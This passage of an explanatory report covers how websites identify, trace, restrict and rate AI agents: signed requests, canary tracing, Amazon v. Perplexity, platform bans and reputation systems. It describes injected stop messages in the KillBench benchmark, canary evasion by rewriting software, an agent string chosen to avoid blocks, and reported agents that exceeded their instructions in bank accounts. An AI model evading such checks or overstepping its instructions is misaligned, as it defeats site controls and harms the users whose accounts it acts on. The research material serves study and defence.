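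Labels are also easy to lose. Someone can strip out hidden data that identifies the operator from an agent's output, and can sometimes remove watermarks too. A missing label is a warning sign only if most honest agents have one. Agent IDs help only when the websites and people that agents deal with can recognise them, so the first operators to adopt them would benefit little.

### Signed web requests

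One form of labelling is already in use on the web. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign the requests it sends to websites, so that nobody else can pass themselves off as that agent. The draft standard by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, sets out the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret.
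2. It publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of the request. It sends the signature along with a note of where to find the public key.
4. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature fits the request.

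A small example shows how a website can use the public key to check a signature that only the private key can produce. Suppose the request is the number 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The agent calculates 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as its signature. The website calculates 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the request. If someone had changed the request to 5 in transit, the remainder would not match it. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real systems use far larger ones and often a different formula. The signature can also cover the website's name and an expiry time, so that a thief can't copy a signed request and use it on another website or much later.

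Bots have long identified themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy, so a scraper could claim to be Google's. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* presents cryptographic signatures as the end of such impersonation. That is fair as long as the company running the bot keeps its private key safe and websites check the signatures.

But a valid signature is no evidence of good conduct. A fraudster can buy a domain name for a dollar, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The website's operator can then link those requests to one key holder and block them together, but still doesn't know who the fraudster is or what they intend. Email sender authentication has the same weakness. Cloudflare therefore tracks behaviour separately. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes BotBase, a directory of both well-behaved and badly behaved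 bots, and says that bots that abuse trust will lose their verified status.

A signature often doesn't identify the user either. IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), the charter of the group writing the standard, describes bots that prove they belong to a company or developer, or are part of a product. The signature identifies the operator if a business runs its own agent and signs the requests, but only the service if thousands of people use an agent on a shared platform. Lee, in *The age of agents*, explains that Cloudflare's "signed agents" category, introduced in August 2025, is for this second kind, where the platform signs the requests but individual users decide what the agent does. The first four members were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. If a signed ChatGPT agent misbehaves on a shop's site, the shop can be confident that the request came through OpenAI's service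 and complain to OpenAI, but only OpenAI can tell which customer was behind it.

An agent can also leave its requests to a website unsigned. If it works through the browser on a user's own computer, as Perplexity's Assistant does, those requests may look much like the user's.

### Progress towards a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. The group was due to send its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026 and a guide to good practice by the end of August, according to its history in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. It adopted the signature protocol as its own draft only on 1 September (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026), and it still has to review that draft.

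Disagreement about the purpose of the work may explain some of the delay. The group's first meeting ended without a clear view of its scope, according to a slide in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*. The work covers search engine crawlers, archives, link checkers and agents acting for individual users, which have different needs. An agent does whatever its current user asks, unlike a search engine, which has one owner and does one job.

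Some participants also worried about who would end up in control. An early version of the charter, IETF's *DRAFT Charter*, said that the design should create no new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. The protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper, because anyone can publish a key, but a small website may rely on Cloudflare's list rather than judge thousands of unfamiliar keys. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that getting on the list requires applying, meeting Cloudflare's policy and sending enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic falls too low. A hobbyist's agent that visits ten websites a week might never qualify, even if it signs every request properly.

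Companies are already using Web Bot Auth, although the standard is not final. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, both Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use it to recognise shopping agents. If shops come to expect signatures from agents that pay by card, the IETF may find it hard to change the method much.

### One user behind a shared agent

A shop that can identify only the agent service, and not the user behind it, can't block one user without blocking everyone who uses that service. Suppose 10,000 of its customers shop through the same service and one of them keeps placing fake orders. The shop must either turn away 9,999 honest customers or keep receiving the fake orders.

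In November 2026, Cloudflare offered its customers a way to block one user of an agent without blocking the agent's other users. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the control, called a hashed user ID. It requires the user to have an account with the shop. When the agent logs in, Cloudflare scrambles the username or similar login details into a code that looks random but is always the same for that account. The shop can then see how much traffic is linked to each code and block individual codes. The feature is optional, and Cloudflare first introduced it to deal with fake and stolen accounts, whether people or bots were using them.

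The code is different on every website, so a user might be "7f3a" at a bookshop and "c91e" at a pharmacy. The two shops therefore can't use the codes to learn that they share a customer or to warn each other about a fraudster. The code identifies an account rather than a person, so someone who opens a new account with a new email address gets a new code, and a visitor who never logs in has none. This hardly matters to a shop when an honest user's agent malfunctions, because the user has no reason to come back under another name and the shop can usually email them.

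On 5 November, Cloudflare published *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation. According to Rijo, the coalition is meant to produce open standards that let an agent prove who runs it and whom it is working for. Cloudflare argues that a website should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent, just as if the user had visited directly. It argues that the company running the agent should be accountable too, since an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

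Cloudflare sells bot controls and would benefit if websites needed more of them, though the problem it describes is real. In November, Cloudflare had not yet named the coalition's members, and the work had not yet gone to the IETF and other standards bodies. The proposals deal mainly with agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. An agent that runs on the user's own computer has no such company to vouch for its user.

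### Marking what the agent reads

Signatures and IDs work only if the agent's operator or service cooperates. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent whose operator doesn't. An investigator places something distinctive, called a canary, in material the agent is about to read. If the agent passes it to a hosted model, the canary ends up in the provider's logs, next to the account that made the call.

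Suppose a scam agent phones people and pretends to be from their bank. A victim reports it to an authorised investigator, perhaps at the police or a phone company, who arranges to take the next call. During the call, the investigator mentions the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 and notes the time. The investigator then sends the model provider the code and a window of a few minutes. The provider searches its logs from that window for the code, finds the session (one continuous run of the agent) that contains it, and looks up the account. It can then warn the account holder or close the account without telling the victim who the account holder is.

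An exact code like this, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary, is enough when the operator isn't trying to hide. The six characters after the prefix allow over two billion combinations, so the code is very unlikely to turn up in another session by chance. But a scammer can run software that rewrites everything the agent hears before it reaches the model, and this might drop or change the code.

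For such cases, the researchers use semantic canaries, which consist of the material's meaning and style. The investigator might play an anxious pensioner who wants to know whether a cancelled boat insurance payment will come back. The scammer's software can rephrase this, but if it replaces the boat insurance with something else, the agent will answer the wrong question. On a web page, the canary could be a particular combination of subject, page type, layout and style. The scammer therefore has to choose between hiding the canary and having an agent that works well.

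Chocron and colleagues tested this on agents that communicate with people, browse the web and carry out cyberattacks. They report near-perfect detection with exact codes when the operator did not try to evade them. Semantic canaries still reliably identified the right session when the researchers rewrote the material to disguise it. Criminals who know about the method will have more time to look for ways around it than these experiments allowed.

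False matches are a bigger danger with semantic canaries, because other people may be discussing similar things. The risk depends on how many properties the investigator chooses and how long the window is. Suppose there are five properties, each with 20 equally likely options, and the provider handles a million unrelated sessions in the ten-minute window (all invented figures). The expected number of sessions that match all five by chance is:

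1,000,000 × (1/20)^5 ≈ 0.3

If the scammer's software might destroy one of the five properties, the provider has to accept sessions that match any four. About 30 innocent sessions then match as well, or about 4,300 if the window is a whole day instead of ten minutes. A second call with newly chosen properties should clear nearly all of the 30, since each has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of matching again. Real conversations are less random than these estimates assume, and common subjects would produce more false matches. The protocol therefore has the provider treat matching accounts as candidates to investigate, so a single match shouldn't be enough to close someone's account.

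### When the canary fails

The method works only while the agent is still active and reading. Hugging Face could have left a fake file containing a code for the intruders to find, but only before it shut them out. It would also have needed to ask several providers to search for the code, because it didn't know which model the agents were using. OpenAI would have needed to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

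The provider has to be honest and competent. Chocron and colleagues assume that it carries out each search faithfully, keeps it secret from the operator and accepts only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, and they exclude providers that work with the criminals. The provider also needs logs to search, which it may not have for customers whose agreements forbid it to keep their data, such as some security companies that use Anthropic's models.

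If the scammer bought access from a reseller, the search leads only to the reseller. That helps mainly if the reseller keeps its own records and operates in a country where the police can ask for them.

The method cannot trace an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there are no provider logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their study, though they include open-weight models that a hosting service runs for its customers. Investigators would have to rely on the server's address, domain registrations and payments, as they do with human criminals. A careful operator leaves few of these traces if they rent nothing and make no money.

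### Privacy and anonymity

Many people have good reasons not to identify themselves online. Someone might ask an agent to compare HIV clinics, find a divorce lawyer or read about a banned religious group. If every agent had to show its user's legal name, each website it visited could link that name to the pages it read. People who browse for themselves are not perfectly anonymous, but they don't usually have to show identification to read a page.

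Chan and colleagues stress that identity binding doesn't require making the identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for instance when someone needs it for legal action. The website would see a code, much as a passer-by sees a number plate. Alternatively, an agent might prove only that a real person is responsible for it. Cloudflare's identity service from August 2026 falls between these two options. It gives users a permanent web address that they can assign to their agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that users can stay pseudonymous.

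These designs help because stopping an agent rarely requires its operator's name. A shop can block a code or a model provider can close an account within minutes. Victims need the name to seek compensation and the police need it to prosecute, but those processes take much longer anyway. So a system could let companies act on codes immediately and require a court order before anyone learns a name.

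It is hard to decide who may ask for the name of the person or company behind an agent. If only a court can order its release, victims face the same delays and borders that slow lawsuits against operators. If companies can ask directly, tracing is faster, but the protection depends on their good behaviour. Chocron and colleagues would allow platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and the police to start a canary search. Their safeguards include limits on how many requests each party can make and a record of every request for later audit.

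A canary search would work as well for tracing an exiled journalist's readers as for tracing a scammer. An authoritarian government could place an unusual phrase in the journalist's article and ask a provider which accounts had an agent read it that day. The protocol relies on the provider to refuse, which may be hard for a provider with offices in that country. An intermediary that holds millions of verified identities would face the same pressure, and hackers would have a strong reason to break into its database.

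Another possibility is to give up tracing and reassure websites in some other way. In April 2026, Cloudflare argued for proving "behavior without proving identity", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*. Two months later, Cloudflare began work with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge on Private Access Control Tokens. A website that already knows a user could give them anonymous tokens to show to other sites (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). For example, a shop where someone has bought books for ten years could in effect vouch for them at a ticket office that has never seen them, without the ticket office learning their name. This may keep out many throwaway accounts, but if the visitor's agent then does harm, an anonymous token gives the victim no name to pursue.

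How much identification is reasonable probably depends on what the agent is doing. A person who orders a sofa has to give a name and address anyway, so linking the agent to them takes away little privacy. Requiring the same for reading a news article would take away a lot of privacy and prevent very little harm. Strict checks would also identify honest people more reliably than criminals, who already have ways around them. A legal identity on file is most useful when an agent belongs to a business or an ordinary user who can be expected to respond when contacted.

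## Websites and platforms that admit, limit or ban agents

A website can block an agent without knowing who operates it, which model it uses or where it runs. It only has to recognise unwanted activity and refuse the requests, which takes less than a second. But a website controls only its own pages, and several of its measures work only if the agent identifies itself or complies.

### From posted rules to a separate entrance

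Most sites have more options than admitting every agent or banning them all.

| Control | What the site does | Does it depend on the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Forbids automated use or sets conditions for it | Yes, though a breach can justify a suspension or a lawsuit |
| robots.txt | Publishes a file listing pages that automated programs should avoid | Yes |
| Rate limit | Refuses requests above a set number | No, but an operator can spread requests over many addresses |
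| Human check | Sets a puzzle or looks for signs of automation | No, but some agents pass |
| Restricted functions | Allows searching, for example, but asks a person to confirm a payment | Only if the site applies the restriction to agents alone and so has to recognise them |
| Account suspension | Closes the customer's account | No, but the operator may open another |
| Agent interface | Offers agents a separate entrance with a fixed list of tasks | Yes, because the agent has to use it |

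A rate limit works best against malfunctions. Suppose a shop allows 60 page requests a minute from each network address. An agent stuck in a loop that sends 1,000 requests a minute gets 60 pages and 940 refusals, and the shop's other customers notice nothing. An attacker with 1,000 hijacked computers can send 50 requests a minute from each, or 50,000 in total, without reaching the limit on any of them.

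Checks that a website visitor is human are less reliable than they used to be. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how sites once recognised automated programs by their inhuman speed, the reputation of their network addresses and traces left by their software. Newer agents can work through a browser where the user is already logged in, and can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that exposed earlier bots.

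A site that admits agents can limit the damage they do by restricting certain functions. According to Rinehart (2026) in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, Shopify, which runs online shops for many retailers, requires shopping agents to include a step in which a person reviews the order. If the person reads it, this step would probably catch a mistaken order for 100 pairs of running shoes.

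A site can also give agents a separate interface. The developer guide *Build agent-friendly websites* from web.dev recommends WebMCP, a method for offering agents a list of explicit tasks. A shop could use it to offer searching and ordering but not password changes. An agent can still reach the password form through the ordinary pages, so the shop has to protect that form as well.

A platform can suspend an account without the agent's cooperation, and the suspension penalizes a customer who may value the account. Pattison and colleagues note that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. That threat is serious for someone with ten years of contacts on X, but a spammer with a new account has very little to lose.

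### Whether agents obey posted rules

A robots.txt file names automated programs and lists the pages each should avoid. In November 2025, Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question (Modern Retail, *The Amazon Effect*, 2025). It also added a rule against a program that collects pages for OpenAI's search engine. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that these rules are not legally binding and the programs can ignore them.

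Pattison and colleagues write that most scrapers have respected robots.txt and still do, though they name Perplexity's crawler as an exception. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, however, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. They changed the robots.txt rules on their institution's websites and watched 130 bots that declared who they were, as well as many anonymous ones, over 40 days.

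Crawlers are also a poor guide to how agents behave. A crawler's developer decides whether it reads robots.txt, but an ordinary browser never checks the file, so an agent that uses an online shop through its user's browser may break a rule it has never seen. A notice on the page itself is more likely to reach the agent, which has to read the page to do its job.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a message on a web page can make a harmful agent stop mid-task. Their benchmark, KillBench, gives agents 550 harmful instructions, such as collecting people's contact details or looking for weaknesses in a website, and places a stop message on the second page that each agent visits. Some messages are legal warnings that cite computer misuse laws, while others use commands or text optimised to make a model refuse. Some of the agents were told to ignore any such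 message, and one used a model whose safety training had been removed.

Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the message, so the researchers leave those out of their main measure:

halt rate = agents that stop at the message ÷ agents that reach it

In a hypothetical example, if 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 40 of the remaining 80 stop at the message, the halt rate is 50%. The researchers also gave agents 250 harmless tasks with the same messages in place, to see how many honest agents each message disrupts.

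In the test, whether an agent stopped depended partly on chance and strongly on which model it used, and every message also disrupted harmless agents. The measured stopping rates are upper limits because the test ensured that any agent that got far enough would read the message. In real use, an operator could filter the message out first, or the agent might never open the page that carries it.

A message that stops all agents might suit a bank that wants no outside agents. It is much less useful to a shop that wants to stop fraudulent agents but admit the ones that bring orders. Neither can rely on the message alone, because the most determined operators will choose a model that ignores it.

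### Who blocked agents in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, several large companies began enforcing such rules against consumer agents. Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a popup saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke the terms they had agreed to. Users of agents from xAI, OpenAI and a company called Instinct also reported trouble on Amazon.

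Banks followed in October. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Charles Schwab, a brokerage, is also blocking agents that try to log in for its clients (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes an article in The Verge, reports that Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets and that Yelp, a review site for local businesses, admits only agents that pay for its data. eBay's user agreement had already banned "buy-for-me agents" by February.

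Most retailers have not gone as far as eBay, according to Rinehart. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy are among the retailers that have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. A Muse user whose agent can't buy running shoes on Amazon can send it to Walmart instead.

### Security reasons and commercial reasons

JPMorgan and Schwab both gave security as their reason. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can usually do whatever the customer can, including moving money, and the bank may not know whether the customer or the agent gave the order. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) mentions an Axios report that some agents had accessed customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The concern is reasonable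 even without a confirmed case, because a mistaken transfer can be hard to reverse.

Yelp's rule is mainly commercial. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*, calls Yelp's position "a price list, not a principle". An agent is no less likely to malfunction because its maker has paid for a licence.

Amazon has given both security and commercial reasons. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that users' passwords go into secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them. Amazon's commercial objection is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity called the lawsuit against it an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the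 Platform* (2026).

A block can be profitable even if no agent ever does any harm. Suppose a shop earns $5 on each order, plus $1 from advertising when the customer browses in person (invented figures). If it admits agents, it earns $5 from each order they place. If it blocks them and 90% of those customers come and buy for themselves, it earns:

0.9 × $6 = $5.40 for each order an agent would have placed

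If only 70% come, it earns $4.20 and would have done better to admit the agents. A block therefore helps a shop that customers can't easily replace and hurts one with many competitors. This may partly explain why Amazon blocks Muse while smaller retailers welcome it.

A site's reason for blocking agents matters when judging what the block achieves. A bank that keeps agents away from transfers may prevent losses that nobody else is in a position to prevent, but a shop may not prevent any harm by blocking a well-behaved agent to protect its advertising.

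### Accidental blocks

Some agents fail even on sites whose owners want their business. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that agents have run into human verification prompts even on partner sites such as Walmart. A tool built to stop scrapers and fraud may register only a fast visitor from a data centre, and it cannot detect that the visitor is there to place an order.

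A user who sees only an error message can't tell whether a site blocked their agent deliberately or by accident. Users have reported that their agents no longer work on Cars.com and on the site of the rail company Amtrak. These companies may have quietly banned agents, or they may have installed a stricter anti-bot tool without thinking about agents.

When a site blocks an agent, the agent's maker can often find out whether the block was a mistake by asking the site, or by signing the agent's requests and trying again. If it was a mistake, the site can add the agent to a list of permitted visitors and recognise it by its signature. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for how agents and businesses communicate, which could make such mistakes rarer.

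Until then, a site that tightens its checks to catch more agents will also stop more people. Neely expects people to face more screens asking them to prove that they are not robots. Sites could avoid some of this by checking less when visitors arrive and more before actions that could cause harm. A shop, for instance, could let unknown agents read product pages at little risk but check them before they place orders, since it may lose a lot if an agent places 500 orders with stolen cards.

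### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser is the first major test of whether a site can use the courts as well as technical blocks against an agent that customers have chosen to use.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues |
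| 9 March 2026 | A district judge granted the injunction |
| 17 March | The appeals court had paused it by the day it was due to take effect |
| 4 August | The appeals court threw the injunction out |
| August | Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider |
| 10 September | The court left its ruling in place |
| 21 September | Amazon filed an amended complaint |

The appeals judge, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, traces the dispute to the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser's software to websites. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store. Perplexity then chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately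 changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California law. The federal statute required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The loss was easy to show because Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

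Judge Maxine Chesney thought the case was close but found strong evidence for Amazon. In her view, the Assistant had users' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's, and the statute required both. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. She also ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected.

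On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without anyone accusing Apple of accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click, while the Assistant acts on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The appeals court didn't fully accept either argument, but it held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

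The court had two further reasons for caution. The statute is mainly criminal, so judges read any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Also, if Perplexity had broken the statute, a shopper who used the Assistant might have been guilty of helping, and the court doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI tool.

The court also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer lasting harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but the court considered this harm too abstract. Amazon also argued that the Assistant created security risks, but Amazon's expert had found only one that involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. An injunction would have reduced consumers' choice.

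Amazon asked for a rehearing and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. After that failed, Amazon amended its complaint. Constantin reports that the new version relies on contract law instead of hacking law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from the company's own servers. The appeals court sent the case back to the district court, where it is still pending. The August ruling settled only the request for a temporary order.

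### A user's permission against a site's refusal

In its August ruling, the court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all, so it didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough when the site forbids the agent.

The same appeals court favoured the site in an earlier case. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page, and it had messages sent through Facebook with its users' permission. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable in 2016. In August, Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. But he did not say that the court had been wrong about permission.

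A company's liability may therefore depend on where its agent runs. Perplexity's Assistant works through a browser on the user's computer. Muse runs on Meta's servers, so if those servers contact a shop directly, Meta looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity does. Only one of the two companies could be liable, even though a customer may see little difference between their products.

Contract law may be more useful to sites. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept, so it can suspend a customer who breaks them. Using those terms against an agent's maker is harder, because the maker may never have agreed to them. Amazon would have to show, for example, that Perplexity accepted the terms by opening its own accounts, or that the law forbids Perplexity from encouraging customers to break the terms they accepted.

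The ruling also leaves sites free to block agents by technical means. Amazon lost its court order in August and blocked Muse less than seven weeks later without asking a judge. It can try to block the Assistant too, though it must first recognise the agent. A user's permission is currently a defence against one kind of lawsuit, but it doesn't get an agent past a block. Pattison and colleagues would change this by giving users a presumptive right to send an agent wherever they may go themselves.

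### What bans did on Reddit

There is more evidence on the effects of banning people from platforms than on the effects of banning agents. In 2015, Reddit closed several of its forums for harassment. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied two of them, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. Working from more than 100 million posts and comments, they compiled lists of the hateful words typical of each forum. They then tracked how often former members used those words elsewhere on Reddit, compared with similar users.

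More members of the banned forums left Reddit than the researchers would have expected without the ban. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many moved to other forums on the site, but hate speech in those forums did not rise significantly, so the ban worked for Reddit. The study could not follow the people who left the site, and the word lists it used to detect hate speech can miss new slang.

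A later ban had a much weaker effect on those who stayed. In 2020, Reddit closed nearly 2,000 communities at once. *The Great Ban* (Cima et al., 2024) analysed 16 million comments by about 17,000 affected users over 14 months. It found that 15.6% of the users left and the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, though about 5% of users became over 70% more toxic than before. The gap between 80% and 6.6% partly reflects the studies' different measures, since general toxicity includes many insults that are not hate speech.

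### Less harm on one site and less harm overall

A platform can measure harm on its own pages, but not what the people it bans do elsewhere. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two banned Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the independent websites their members set up. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the r/The_Donald members who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on the new site.

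Suppose 1,000 scammers on a marketplace each cheat one person a day. The marketplace bans them all, 600 give up, and 400 move to a smaller site with weaker checks. If those 400 still cheat one person a day each, the total falls from 1,000 victims a day to 400. If the weaker checks let them cheat two people a day each, it falls only to 800. The marketplace reports a 100% fall in both cases, but the real falls are 60% and 20%. If each remaining scammer cheated more than 2.5 people a day, the ban would increase the total number of victims.

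Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger study that looked beyond single platforms. It covered 165 bans of 101 online influencers and used Google searches and Wikipedia page visits to measure how much attention they still got anywhere online. A year later, attention was 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia than the researchers estimated it would have been without the bans. This is good evidence that large platforms give people an audience they can't fully rebuild elsewhere, although attention is only a rough stand-in for harm.

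Agents differ from Reddit's users in ways that probably weaken these effects. When a community is banned, many members don't follow it to a new site because moving takes effort or because their friends have left. An agent has no such attachments, and its operator can tell it to try every marketplace on a list. The people who run a scam agent may give up when it stops making money, but moving takes them less work than it took the members of a banned forum.

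Agents that need an audience are limited by how many people use the sites that admit them. A scam agent banned from a dating app with 10 million users can move to one with 10,000 within minutes, but it will find far fewer people to deceive there. An agent that looks for weak passwords can use any poorly protected website. A ban protects the users of the site that imposes it, but the agent can still try other sites unless their operators learn what the first site's operator knew about it.

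## Reputation systems and blocklists

A shop that bans a scam agent can warn other shops by adding the agent's account or address to a shared record that they check before dealing with anyone. The harshest such record is a blocklist, a list of addresses, domains or accounts that its users refuse to deal with. Ratings are milder, since a badly rated seller can stay in business but gets fewer customers or lower prices.

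### When a good record is worth keeping

A record of conduct deters cheating if other people see it, treat its holder better or worse because of it, and the holder can't cheaply start again. Cheating does not pay when:

G < c + L

G is the one-time gain from cheating, c is the cost of a new identity, and L is the present value of the good standing a cheater loses while rebuilding a reputation.

Suppose a well-rated seller earns $10 a week more than an unknown one and would need 20 weeks to rebuild its rating (invented figures). If a dollar next week is worth 99 cents today, then:

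L = $10 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰) ≈ $180

If a seller can gain $500 by taking payments and delivering nothing, it still comes out $320 ahead after losing a reputation worth $180. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if a new identity costs more than about $320.

A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation determines how much business others entrust to it. They separate the rating from the length of the record behind it, because a perfect score from three customers is worth less than the same score from 3,000. As both grow, the agent has more to lose but also handles more money it could take. An agent that has filled $50 orders honestly for a year may disappear with the money when someone trusts it with $5,000.

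One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A $400 deposit would be enough in the example, because the seller would then lose $580 to gain $500. But Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest business more expensive, and a small operator may not have $400 to tie up.

### Cheap names and distrust of newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can change their names freely. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

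If names are permanent, players can trust strangers and punish only known cheats. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can take a new name and be trusted again each time. The group can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players cheat them at first and the newcomers accept it. Under this rule, a player who cheats an established partner gets 2 points instead of 1, but loses 1 point in the next round instead of earning 1. The later loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1, so cheating isn't worth it for anyone likely to stay.

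Honest newcomers face this distrust too. A group could avoid this by threatening to end all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single vandal or typing mistake would end it. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting every newcomer.

A community can make newcomers more trustworthy by charging an entry fee, which makes a new identity more expensive but also keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Alternatively, an issuer could give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for each community, unconnected to their legal name. A person whom the community expels then can't return, though nobody there learns who they are. The issuer has to make sure that nobody applies twice, which is hard without some way to tie each application to a person's identity.

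### What a good rating was worth on eBay

After each sale on eBay, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay showed the seller's net score to future buyers. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues measured what this score was worth. One of the researchers, a postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000, sold 198 matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot in each pair under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names, assigning the lots at random.

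Under the established name, 63% of lots sold, compared with 56% under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name, although the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 19%.

A premium of that size deters only modest frauds. A seller with sales of $1,000 a week who loses 8.1% of them for 20 weeks has an L of about $1,460, but the same seller could gain $2,000 by taking two weeks of payments and shipping nothing. Something other than ratings, such as refunds or prosecution, has to deter that seller.

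The researchers then gave some of the new names one or two complaints and sold another 35 pairs. The complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay, though complaints help predict trouble. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemish got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one blemish. Other studies found that buyers do react to complaints. In a study of collectible coins, a third complaint cut the price by 11%.

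Complaints were also rare, which made it harder to tell sellers apart. Only 1% of sellers' ratings were negative, partly because buyers seem to have feared a negative rating in return. Friedman and Resnick mention a buyer who received a cheque for more than the purchase price after a mix-up, along with a request not to leave a bad comment.

### Email's system

Email is an older case of strangers contacting each other automatically, and mail companies have built a reputation system around it. Three checks establish which domain is responsible for a message:

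- **SPF:** the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM:** the sending server signs the message, and the owner publishes a key for checking the signature, much as in Web Bot Auth.
- **DMARC:** the owner publishes what receivers should do if neither check confirms the domain in the "From" line, such as rejecting the message.

If a fraudster forges a bank's address, the message fails the checks and the receiver can reject it. As with signed web requests, passing the checks doesn't show that a sender is honest, so the receiver also needs a record of the sender's past behavior.

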